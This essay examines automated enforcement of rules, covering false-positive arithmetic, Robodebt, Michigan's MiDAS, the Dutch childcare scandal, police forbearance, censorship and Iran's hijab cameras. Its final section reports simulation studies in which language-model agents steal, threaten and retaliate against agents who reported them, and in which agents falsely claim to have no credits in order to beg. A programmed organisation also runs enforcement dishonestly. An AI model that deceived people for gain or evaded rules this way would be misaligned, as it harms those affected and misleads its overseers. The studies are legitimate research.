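Suppose a benefits agency checks 1,000,000 cases, of which 1 per cent involve a violation. Its system flags 95 per cent of the violators and 2 per cent of everyone else. That means it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 violators and 19,800 of the 990,000 people who did nothing wrong, so about two out of three flags are false positives.

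The system's accuracy hasn't changed in the other rows of this table. Only the share of violators has.

| Share of cases with a violation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |

When a system succeeds in deterring people, violations become rarer and a larger share of the people it accuses are innocent. A penalty that seemed reasonable at the start then becomes harder to defend. If 1 per cent of cases involve a violation, the agency would have to cut the share of innocent cases it flags from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for nine out of ten flags to be correct.

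Repeated checks increase an honest claimant's risk of being wrongly flagged. If the system checks a claimant every fortnight and each check has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging them, they have a 41 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same unusual job or misspelt name may trigger the system every time. A smaller group of people would then receive most of the wrong flags.

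This matters a great deal if a flag leads straight to a debt or a penalty, but little if an official reviews the file first and has time to do it properly.

### Robodebt

Australia had matched welfare claims against tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, officials picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). That was about 14 times as many as under the old system for those years. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal.

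The old reviews had probably recovered most of the money, so the new ones extended to files where an overpayment was less likely. This corresponds to moving down the table above. Income averaging then added a separate, serious error.

Recipients had to disprove the debt. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted replied. Some letters went to old addresses, and if the person didn't reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. It could also automatically add a 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee". That penalty required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and the averaged figure couldn't provide it.

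The averaging was automatic, but officials chose to rely on it after the social services department's own lawyers warned that it might not be lawful. They also left the department's phone number for such cases off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and they presented the scheme to the Cabinet without mentioning averaging. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The royal commission found that welfare fraud was "miniscule".

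The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one official intentionally misled the social services department in 2015 and another misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC called both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official for prosecution, because important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

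In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme. *Robodebt victims share in millions...* (SBS News, 2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan automated accusations of fraud as well as debts. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, the system sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Many people had stopped using those accounts, and the system could treat a failure to reply as evidence of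 fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person hadn't worked.

At the time, Michigan's penalty for larger frauds was four times the amount taken. Someone the system wrongly accused of taking $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000, including the repayment. Lawmakers had set this penalty for deliberate fraud, but the system applied it to people who had made a mistake or hadn't replied.

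Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state review of 22,427 cases decided by computer alone found 93 per cent of the fraud findings wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year. Both percentages are shares of fraud accusations, not of all claims, so a system that wrongly flags only a small percentage of claimants could still produce them.

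The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. This income gave the state little reason to look for errors, though it doesn't prove that anybody designed the system to raise money. In 2015 the agency promised that employees would check the system's findings. The state later reduced the penalty for a first fraud to the amount taken, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

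MiDAS later had the opposite problem. A state audit covering 20 months found that the agency had set penalties too low in 49.4 per cent of cases and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. This was partly because nobody had programmed the software for all the emergency benefits introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that for some of these claims MiDAS could neither issue a fraud finding nor impose a penalty. Automation therefore doesn't always make punishment harsher, because it applies whatever rules the programmers put in to every case of the same kind.

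### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials made the most damaging decisions in the Dutch benefits scandal, which people often cite as a warning about algorithms. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) explains that the tax authority used a self-learning model to identify suspicious applications for benefits. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory. The model selected applications for review but didn't decide whether anyone was guilty. Staff then asked for documents and checked them by hand.

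The severity came from an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent left part of the required personal contribution unpaid, or a signature was missing, officials reclaimed the childcare allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and still owed €100 of the contribution would have to repay the full €10,000. In 2014, tax officials suggested reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but the social affairs ministry didn't want the change.

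No law explicitly required the harsher rule. In 2009 the government's own lawyer had advised that officials could reduce the allowance instead of cancelling it, and called the strict reading only "arguable". The tax authority chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest repayment demands because their allowances had been the largest.

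Parents whom officials suspected of malice or gross negligence couldn't get a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to pay in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on these grounds, often because a parent had reported late that childcare had ended.

A special anti-fraud team also investigated childcare agencies, and officials then stopped payments to whole groups of parents before examining them individually. Senior officials described the approach as "80% wrong/20% correct", but nobody had data to support those figures. The approach did not require an algorithm. The tax authority had a financial motive here too, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

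The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind" to the injustice, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The cost of putting it right is approaching €12 billion, and the responsible minister hopes to finish by the end of 2027, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

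The number of victims remains uncertain. The government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims by 2025, but Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised. Seven people involved in the assessments gave that figure to the newspaper *NRC*. Each wrongly recognised parent received at least €30,000, and the government isn't asking for it back. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published in November 2026 that widened the state's liability to include harm to the children of an affected parent.

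### Child benefit and travel records in Britain

The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in 2025, when the UK tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country and not returned. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where the UK border system doesn't record a return. Others had booked a flight and never taken it. HMRC stopped the payments before asking the families to prove that they still lived in the UK.

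A check against payroll records would have shown that many of the parents were still working in the country, but HMRC had left this check out of the process. HMRC restored it and apologised after the press reported the errors. The penalty was only a suspended payment, and HMRC corrected its mistake within months, much faster than Australia or the Netherlands had. But it had again treated a gap in its own data as evidence against the claimant.

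### Are machines fairer than police officers?

Human enforcement can also be unfair, and a stop by an armed officer can do much more harm than a ticket sent by mail. A *New York Times* investigation in 2021 found that in five years, American police had killed more than 400 drivers and passengers who had no gun or knife and weren't being pursued for a violent crime. An advocate interviewed in Streetsblog USA's *Do Automated Cameras Make Our Streets Safer?* (2021) criticizes camera fines but accepts that cameras avoid the dangers of these stops.

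Officers also treat drivers differently. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) compared location data from Lyft drivers in Florida with police records, so they knew the drivers' actual speeds. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines. A speed camera that measures every car the same way removes the officer's discretion over whom to stop and how much to fine them.

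The most direct comparison comes from Chicago, where Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) used mobile phone data to estimate who was driving on each street. On streets where half the drivers were black, black drivers received about 54 per cent of camera tickets but made up about 70 per cent of police stops. Police stop people for many reasons besides speeding, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the camera tickets were much closer to black drivers' share of traffic.

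Cameras that treat every car the same can still affect some neighbourhoods more than others. ProPublica found in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly black and Hispanic postal areas received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Wide, fast roads explained part of the difference, and late fees made the tickets more expensive for people who couldn't pay at once. It is also unclear how many police stops cameras replace, since a city can install them and keep stopping just as many cars. A study covered by Streetsblog USA in 2024 found "little evidence" that cameras limit violent encounters during minor traffic stops.

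Consistency helps most when the machine measures the violation directly, as a speed camera can, and the penalty is small. Robodebt also treated people consistently, but it applied the same faulty calculation to all of them, and caseworkers who would have noticed the mistake no longer saw the files. A faulty rule applied to everyone in a database can harm many more people than a biased officer, who affects only the people he or she meets.

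## When do authorities tolerate evasion, and is that tolerance worth keeping?

Unlicensed street vendors work in plain view of the police in cities across Latin America. The police may be too few to stop them, the vendors may be paying officers to ignore them, or the mayor may have decided to leave them alone. The law goes unenforced in all three cases, but only the mayor's decision is tolerance. A camera that counted vendors might help a city with too few police, but it would change little where the mayor already knows about the vendors and has chosen not to act.

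The political scientist Alisha Holland calls such a decision forbearance, which she defines in *Forbearance* (2016) as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law". Repealing a rule is not forbearance, because the authority can no longer go back to enforcing it.

Holland's explanation is mainly electoral. A mayor who clears vendors off the pavements takes away poor voters' income, often in a country with little social welfare to replace it. Leaving vendors and squatters alone costs the treasury almost nothing and shows poor voters that the mayor is on their side. Holland told Princeton Alumni Weekly that officials also go easy on laws the rich tend to break, such as tax laws.

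### Telling tolerance from weakness

In *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, Holland infers mayors' motives by comparing police operations against vendors across districts of Lima, Santiago and Bogotá. In Lima and Santiago, where districts elect their own mayors, districts with a larger share of poor residents had less enforcement. A district's poverty mattered much less in Bogotá, where the whole city elects one mayor. Differences in police resources did not explain the results well.

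Another method is to track where cases stop in the enforcement process. *Enforcement Process Tracing* (Bozçağa and Holland, 2018) applies it to squatters in Colombia and building permits in Turkey. Suppose a city's inspectors find 1,000 illegal houses, report 900 and obtain 800 demolition orders, but the mayor's office sends crews to only 40. The inspectors can evidently do their job, so unless the city has too few crews, the mayor is probably holding the cases back. If two overworked inspectors had reported only 50 houses, the city's inability to enforce the law would be the better explanation.

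| Explanation | Who escapes punishment | Likely effect of more staff | Likely effect of a change in political incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Whoever is hardest to catch | Enforcement rises | Small |
| Corruption | Whoever pays | More officials may collect bribes | Small, unless leaders turn on corrupt officials |
| Forbearance | A group whose support or calm the authority wants | Small | Enforcement can start or stop quickly |

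The categories overlap, because a politician can withhold punishment for money as well as for votes. It also matters who decides not to enforce a rule. Sri Lankan filling stations that sold fuel without scanning customers' codes were doing favours the government hadn't approved.

Holland's evidence is strongest for the cities she studied. Urban Studies Online's *Book review* of her 2017 book finds her extension of the theory to more countries less convincing. Authoritarian governments worry less about losing elections, but they may still tolerate violations because they need what the violators provide or fear the reaction to a crackdown.

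### North Korea's markets

North Korea's government fed most of its people through state rations until the system collapsed in the famine of the mid-1990s, which killed at least several hundred thousand people. Survivors traded food and household goods in markets that were mostly illegal. The state could not supply the food itself, so officials largely tolerated the markets, and in 2003 the government legalised many of them. Once harvests had improved, it tried to regain control of the trade. It banned private grain sales in 2005 and later barred younger women from trading. Many traders bribed officials to ignore the rules.

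The harshest attempt came on 30 November 2009. The government replaced every 100 old won with one new won and limited how much each household could exchange, at first to 100,000 old won, or roughly $30 at the informal rate. A trader who had saved 500,000 old won would have received 1,000 new won for the first 100,000 and lost the rest. The authorities also closed markets and banned foreign currency.

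State shops could not supply what the markets had sold. Food prices soared, and by February 2010 the government was letting markets reopen. The premier reportedly apologised, and South Korean media later reported that the party's finance chief had been executed.

This roughly tested whether the markets had survived because the state allowed them or because it was weak. The government could wipe out traders' savings within days, so its earlier restraint was partly a choice. But it couldn't keep the markets closed without another way to feed people, so it could revoke its tolerance only briefly. Many North Koreans moved their savings into Chinese yuan and dollars, which their government could not cancel. By 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had counted 436 officially approved markets, which pay fees to the state. In the early 2020s the government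 again tried to move grain sales into its own shops.

### China's porous censorship

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that China's internet controls work well even though people can get around them. She describes three methods. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the government directs mostly at journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Flooding buries unwelcome news under other material. Friction makes information slow or inconvenient to reach, for example by blocking a foreign website that a VPN can still open.

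Even a small delay can keep most people from reading a blocked article. If they would spend five minutes trying to reach it and it takes twenty, they read something else and may never notice the censorship. A scientist or dissident willing to spend an hour gets through. The government avoids a confrontation with these determined users, and most of the public never sees the blocked material.

An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang supports part of this account. They gave Beijing university students free access to a tool for getting past the blocks, and nearly half didn't use it. Free access alone had little effect on how much politically sensitive news the students read. But when the researchers also temporarily encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites, those students kept reading such news afterwards. Low demand therefore kept the censorship effective as much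 as the technical barrier did.

Friction works less well when it suddenly takes away something people already use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that the block led many users to get VPNs, which also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and other blocked sites.

It is harder to show that the gaps are deliberate, because a government that couldn't close them would look much the same from outside. The authorities can punish individuals when they want to. In 2023, police in Hebei province confiscated more than a million yuan from a programmer who had used a VPN to work for a foreign company, while millions of other people kept using VPNs.

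### Iran's dress code

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. Security forces killed more than 500 people in the protests that followed, and the authorities then relaxed enforcement to keep the peace, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). They suspended the morality patrols but later reintroduced them, as RFE/RL's *Iran's New Hijab Law Seen As 'Vengeful Act' Against Women* reports.

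The state was also automating detection. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Resorts to Security Cameras, Ostracism to Deter Unveiled Women* describes the new camera surveillance of April 2023. The Iran scholar Blout describes a woman who walked through a historic square in Isfahan in 2024 with her scarf around her neck. Within fifteen minutes, she received a text message telling her to "correct" her clothing. Her father received one too and called to scold her for endangering the family, which added to her punishment at almost no expense to the authorities.

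Parliament then approved much harsher penalties. UN experts said the new law provided for up to 15 years in prison and possible death sentences, applied to children as young as 12, and required citizens to take part in surveillance, according to UN News' *Iran* (2024). The London-based broadcaster Iran International reported in December 2024 that President Masoud Pezeshkian had declined to promulgate it, although officials continued to enforce the existing rules. The Supreme National Security Council shelved the law. Alliance of Iranian Women's *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (2025) dates this to September 2024, but the UN experts still expected the law to take effect in December, so December is more likely.

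Automated enforcement continued after the law was shelved, and text warnings spread. One Tehran taxi driver, who said most of his female passengers were unveiled, had received two. By October 2025 officials were relying less on street patrols and more on undercover agents, prosecutions and the closure of businesses that served unveiled women, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran’s New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025).

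Enforcement eased again in 2026. Security forces killed thousands of people during nationwide protests in January, and war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that by the summer the patrols had largely disappeared from the streets of the main cities. Government offices still enforced the code, though sometimes half-heartedly. At one finance office, an employee asked a woman to wear a scarf only until she had passed the entrance.

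In September an Iranian official said that "war conditions" prevented the authorities from enforcing hijab rules as widely as they wanted, according to Iran International's *War conditions curb mandatory hijab crackdown, Iranian official says* (2026). AP reports that the new head of the Basij, a state militia, told his commanders to deal with headscarves without harming internal cohesion. By then the authorities had briefly closed some Tehran cafés but had not gone further.

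The Jerusalem Post's *Iran targets cafes, theaters in widening hijab and cultural crackdown* describes action by the Iranian authorities in the autumn against venues over hijab, music and physical contact on stage. Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026) reports that on 10 November the judiciary announced several arrests on Iranshahr Street, a popular meeting place in central Tehran where security forces had raided and closed businesses. Those arrested were accused of encouraging women to defy the dress code. In late 2026 the dress code is still law and many women ignore it in the street, but the authorities are again punishing the places where they gather and the people accused of encouraging them.

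Although cameras made detection easy, Iran did not punish every woman they could find. Enforcement fell when the risk of unrest rose, as we would expect if the authorities were practicing forbearance. But the war may also have taken police and money away from the dress code, so some of the decline could be because Iran was less able to enforce it.

### The argument for an enforcement gap

Some legal scholars would keep a gap between the law and its enforcement even in a democracy. They start from the premise that many laws are broader than anyone wants to enforce. In an experiment that Hartzog and colleagues draw on, a program could have issued more than 500 speeding tickets to a typical driver on a one-hour commute. At most two police cars were watching that route on any given day. The legislators who set the limit probably expected the police to catch few speeders and to use judgement about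 those they caught. The scholars' premise is convincing for traffic and other minor offences, but much less so for murder.

The next premise is that violations help reveal bad laws. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that departures from the rules give judges and legislators alternatives to consider, much as genetic variation in a species gives natural selection variants to select from. He cites blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed.

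That example only partly supports him. Officials stopped prosecuting blasphemy because opinion had already changed, so people learned little from the violations. An unenforced law can also survive for decades because hardly anyone suffers from it. Denmark's blasphemy law went unused after 1971 until 2017, when prosecutors charged a man who had burned a Quran. Parliament repealed the law within months, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

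The last premise is that reform has often begun with disobedience. Custers points to apartheid in South Africa and racial segregation in the United States, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves. People without a fair vote had to break the law before anyone would negotiate with them. Hartzog and colleagues give Gandhi and Martin Luther King as further examples.

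Gandhi and King broke laws openly and went to jail for it, which helped them win support. A system that made their marches impossible would have stopped them, but a camera that identified every marcher might not have. The value of civil disobedience is therefore a stronger argument against prevention than against reliable detection. Detection matters more to people who can't risk publicity. For decades, gay couples in many American states lived together even though the law banned their sexual relationships, because the police seldom enforced it in private homes. Their friends and relatives got to know them, and some changed their minds. But the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 2003 only after an arrest in Texas in 1998 led to a legal challenge.

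Hartzog and colleagues conclude from these premises that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should keep another stage slow and under human control. In Modesto, California, a police officer reviewed about 40 possible red-light violations a day and rejected around 20 per cent of them because the photograph was poor or the case was too close. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot. Iowa City's rule preserves human judgement but gives up nearly all the savings and much of the deterrence.

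Custers is more moderate. He calls a right to break the law an oxymoron and would instead give discretion to officers and judges, who would normally enforce the rule but could make an exception if they explained it. Software could record the exceptions, which would show whether officers were treating similar cases alike.

Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, warns instead that people who never have to decide whether to obey may lose the habit of moral judgement, and with it the ability to criticise the law. He presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened. He treats the problem as one of degree, because he accepts that it would be hard to object to a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit or stops a drunk driver from starting it.

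### Who benefits from the gap?

An enforcement gap doesn't protect everyone equally. Hartzog and colleagues concede that police discretion has allowed racial bias, and the Florida drivers who received more tickets than white drivers at the same speed are an example. Rich people can often hire a lawyer or hide a violation in complicated accounts. Holland's vendors are a partial counterexample, because forbearance gives them an income. But vendors have no licence and squatters have no title, so a new mayor can evict them. Holland also argues that forbearance helps perpetuate the poor welfare policies that made it necessary.

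Authorities can also use tolerance as a means of control. If nearly every trader in a North Korean market has broken some rule, an official can lawfully arrest whichever one complains. Pourostad's *Hijab in Iran: From Tolerance at State Rallies to Clampdowns in Cafés*, published by Radio Farda, contrasts the authorities' acceptance of unveiled women at pro-government gatherings with their action against cafés. The women's rights activist Mansoureh Shojaee told RFE/RL that the government's message was "I don't mind women without hijab as long as they accept me". A state may benefit more from enforcing a rule only against its critics, since enforcing it against everyone would also anger its supporters.

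Another objection is that legislators should repeal bad laws openly, and that full enforcement would make them do it. *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an essay by the lawyer Steven Foster in Anchoring Truths, sets out this case before rejecting perfect enforcement on other grounds. If cameras fined everyone who drove one mile an hour over the limit, voters would complain and their representatives would raise the limit. The Danish and Texan cases give this some support, because both laws fell after the authorities had enforced them.

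Campaigning to repeal a law works best when the law affects many voters and the fines are small. A majority that never feels the effects of a law has little reason to repeal it, and people without a vote can't force the majority to act. Even a successful campaign takes time, and meanwhile people pay the fines or go to prison. The case for leaving a gap in enforcement is therefore strongest where people have no fair way to change the law. But a government can also most easily withdraw its tolerance from anyone it dislikes in those places.

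In a working democracy, repeal is usually the better remedy for a rule that nobody wants enforced. Gaps in enforcement are still useful for rules that are sensible in general but wrong in particular cases. Custers gives the example of a man speeding because his wife has gone into labour. A reasonable official would not insist on fining him, even though his case is no reason to abolish the speed limit.

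### A tolerance written into software

A police officer can ignore a car that is slightly over the limit without writing the decision down, but a speed camera needs a set threshold. New York City's cameras ticket only drivers who exceed the limit by more than 10 mph. British police guidance suggests a threshold of 10 per cent plus 2 mph over the limit, so enforcement in a 30 mph zone normally starts at 35. AI systems that classify photographs also need a threshold, usually a minimum confidence score for whether a violation took place. Raising that threshold is partly a way to tolerate violations and partly a way to avoid false positives, as in facial recognition.

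If officials don't choose the threshold, a programmer will. The experiment behind the 500 tickets asked 52 programmers to write software to enforce the speed limit, using the same data on a car's speed during a recorded drive and the limits along the route. Some programs issued no tickets, and others issued one for every reading above the limit. Each program contained a policy on leniency that no legislature had debated. A detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed reduced the differences between programs but didn't eliminate them.

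Custers expects officials to find it harder to ignore a violation once a machine has flagged it. That is plausible where courts, journalists or opposition parties can ask to see the record. In Iran, officials could leave flagged women alone for as long as they wanted.

An explicit threshold has some advantages over an officer's discretion, because it applies to every driver alike and voters can debate it. But drivers who learn the threshold may treat it as the real limit, so a city that wants people to drive at 30 may have to post a lower limit or reduce the margin it allows above it. A fixed threshold also makes no exception for emergencies, so a man fined for speeding while driving his wife to hospital still needs an official who can cancel the fine.

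Automated detection could provide the information that Custers fears losing. A city can use cameras to count speeding drivers without fining them. If most drivers on a wide road travel at 35 in a 30 zone and crashes are rare, the city has a reason to raise the limit. It needs only the count for this, and if it also keeps the number plates, a later government could use them to punish drivers whom this one chose not to fine.

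## What do AI agents do when rules are enforced in simulated societies?

Researchers can try out four enforcement policies on the same simulated residents from the same starting point, which a city can't do with real ones. Each simulated resident is an AI agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as tools for moving, voting or stealing. Most of these experiments test how agents respond to enforcement, but in a few, a language model does the enforcing.

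### A town where nobody enforced the law

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each had a profession, lasting memories and access to more than 120 tools. The agents steadily lost energy, needed credits to recharge and died if their energy ran out. Their instructions described violence and theft as crimes, but no police acted on complaints. The agents could penalise or remove one another only by a vote with 70 per cent approval.

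The researchers set up five versions of the town that differed only in the language models behind the agents. The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

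Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that its general outcome stayed the same. They published figures for only one representative run of each, so the table doesn't show how much the counts varied. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

The agents seem to have died from running out of energy, not from crime. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but died within a week because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. Judging by the logs, the Grok agents probably ran out of energy too. Agents with no recorded crimes could still be dishonest. In the Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. A system that checked only for use of the forbidden tools would have missed all 18.

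The agents' neighbours may have mattered too. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the more law-abiding agents around them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and a different model played the resident whose profile called for conflict, so the assignment of roles may explain part of the drop.

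### Punishing crimes or blocking them

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) added enforcement to a smaller version of the town, which they rebuilt from the published instructions and logs because they couldn't get the original software. It had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. Every agent used a newer Grok model, because the Grok town had turned out worst. A punch or a threat earned 80 points of "Influence", which raised the agent's pay, whereas crime in the original town gained the offender nothing of value. The researchers chose that reward in trial runs so that the town would have at least ten crimes a day.

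The second study compared four policies over five runs each. Under two of them, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and the offender paid a penalty as soon as the report was proven. One of these policies based the odds of proof on how often police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. The other made proof certain, because every action left a signed entry in a shared record. Under the last policy, the software blocked the four crimes.

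| Policy | Crimes in five runs | By the agent Anchor | By the other nine | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Realistic odds of proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 17 |
| Certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, had a profile instructing it to "manufacture productive conflict", and it committed 90 per cent of the crimes in the study. The other agents committed fewer crimes with enforcement than without it, and the fewest when proof was certain.

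The difference of 70 crimes over five runs could easily be chance, because the number of crimes in a single run ranged from 2 to 123 when proof was certain. It therefore doesn't show that enforcement increased crime overall. The study also barely tested deterrence, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. Few victims walked to the police station, so there were only 4 proven reports per 100 crimes when proof was certain, and 6 when it wasn't. Offenders lost 210 points for a proven report. At 4 proven reports per 100 crimes, the expected penalty was about 9 points per crime, while a threat gained the offender 80.

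The zero in the last row was guaranteed, because the software couldn't carry out a crime. But agents who knew about the block also made only 37 attempts, about a fifth of the number of crimes in the town without enforcement. Anchor made 36 of them. Blocking works less well if agents can switch to another crime. In an earlier study, the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance of threats and moved on to punching.

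### When victims could report from anywhere

In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere. Reports rose from 4 to 33 per 100 crimes when proof was certain, and from 16 to 32 when the odds were realistic.

Reports now succeeded far more often with the shared record (36 of 39) than under realistic odds (21 of 50). The towns with certain proof had 118 crimes in total, compared with 154 in the others, and they had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. The nine agents other than Anchor committed 11 crimes with certain proof and 28 without it. But the agents were also told in their instructions how likely proof was, and this alone may have discouraged them from committing crimes.

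Even with certain proof, threats still brought a net gain on average. Victims reported a third of all threats, so the expected penalty was about 69 points, below the gain of 80. If they had reported two in five, the expected penalty would have been 84 points, so by Becker's rule a modest increase in reporting should have stopped the threats.

Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 penalties in this study, probably wouldn't have stopped committing crimes. A punished agent typically committed another crime on its next turn, one simulated hour later. The same agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 penalties, and seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained to reoffend. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. A penalty took away some of its points but didn't change its instructions.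 Drivers in Rajasthan, by contrast, stayed cautious for months after the police checkpoints had gone.

Reporting was also dangerous. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, 15 under realistic odds and 17 with certain proof. Some may have been coincidental, since Anchor attacked so often. Blocking avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a crime.

### A dishonest enforcer

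The last study divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the enforcement system. While that organisation was honest, both an ordinary central system and the shared record blocked every crime. The researchers then programmed the organisation to cheat. Under the central system, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against others. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations could check each action themselves in the shared record.

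These results follow from how the researchers programmed the two systems, but the agents' reactions do not. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the victims to stop complaining or to fight back.

All four studies used one model, with at most five runs for each policy and no tests of statistical significance. Because one agent committed most of the crimes, the studies mainly tested whether penalties could restrain a character that its designers had told to cause trouble. The researchers also have a stake in the outcome, since two of them designed the shared-record system and all three designed the rules that block actions in it. They reduced that concern by registering their hypotheses in advance and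 publishing every run. The case for blocking doesn't depend on their product, because the ordinary system did just as well when it was run honestly. The studies didn't measure how much blocking hinders agents who have a legitimate use for a forbidden action.

### Choosing once and living with the consequences

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the threat of punishment was very effective at deterring simulated people from crime. They created 10,000 profiles with an age, income, education and other traits, and asked a language model to choose what each person would do when tempted to break the law. The temptations included stealing from a luxury shop, attacking someone with a bottle in a bar, and taking part in the sex trade, and each scenario had two legal options and one illegal one.

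The researchers then added a sentence about punishment, at six levels of severity. When told that people rarely got into trouble, many more of the simulated people chose the crime. In the results for one developed country, nobody chose any of the three crimes once told that serious consequences were likely. The scale mixed the chance of punishment with its severity, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

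Wang and colleagues also compared official crime rates with the choices the models made when nothing was said about punishment. For the same country, one model chose theft in 1.16 per cent of cases, close to the recorded 1.35 thefts per 100 people. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the official figure counts thefts across a whole population, while the simulated one is the share of people who would steal in one invented situation. The other model chose assault in 36 per cent of cases for a country with a recorded rate of 0.01 per cent. The researchers suggest that such countries fail to record many crimes, but this can hardly explain a more than 3,000-fold difference.

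A test with a single choice leaves out most of what happened in the simulated towns. The warning appears next to the options, and the model only has to work out which answer suits a person who has just read it. Nobody has to report the crime, no penalty is imposed, and the model never has to decide what to do after being penalized. In the towns, agents received their role again at every turn, and a past penalty was one event among many.

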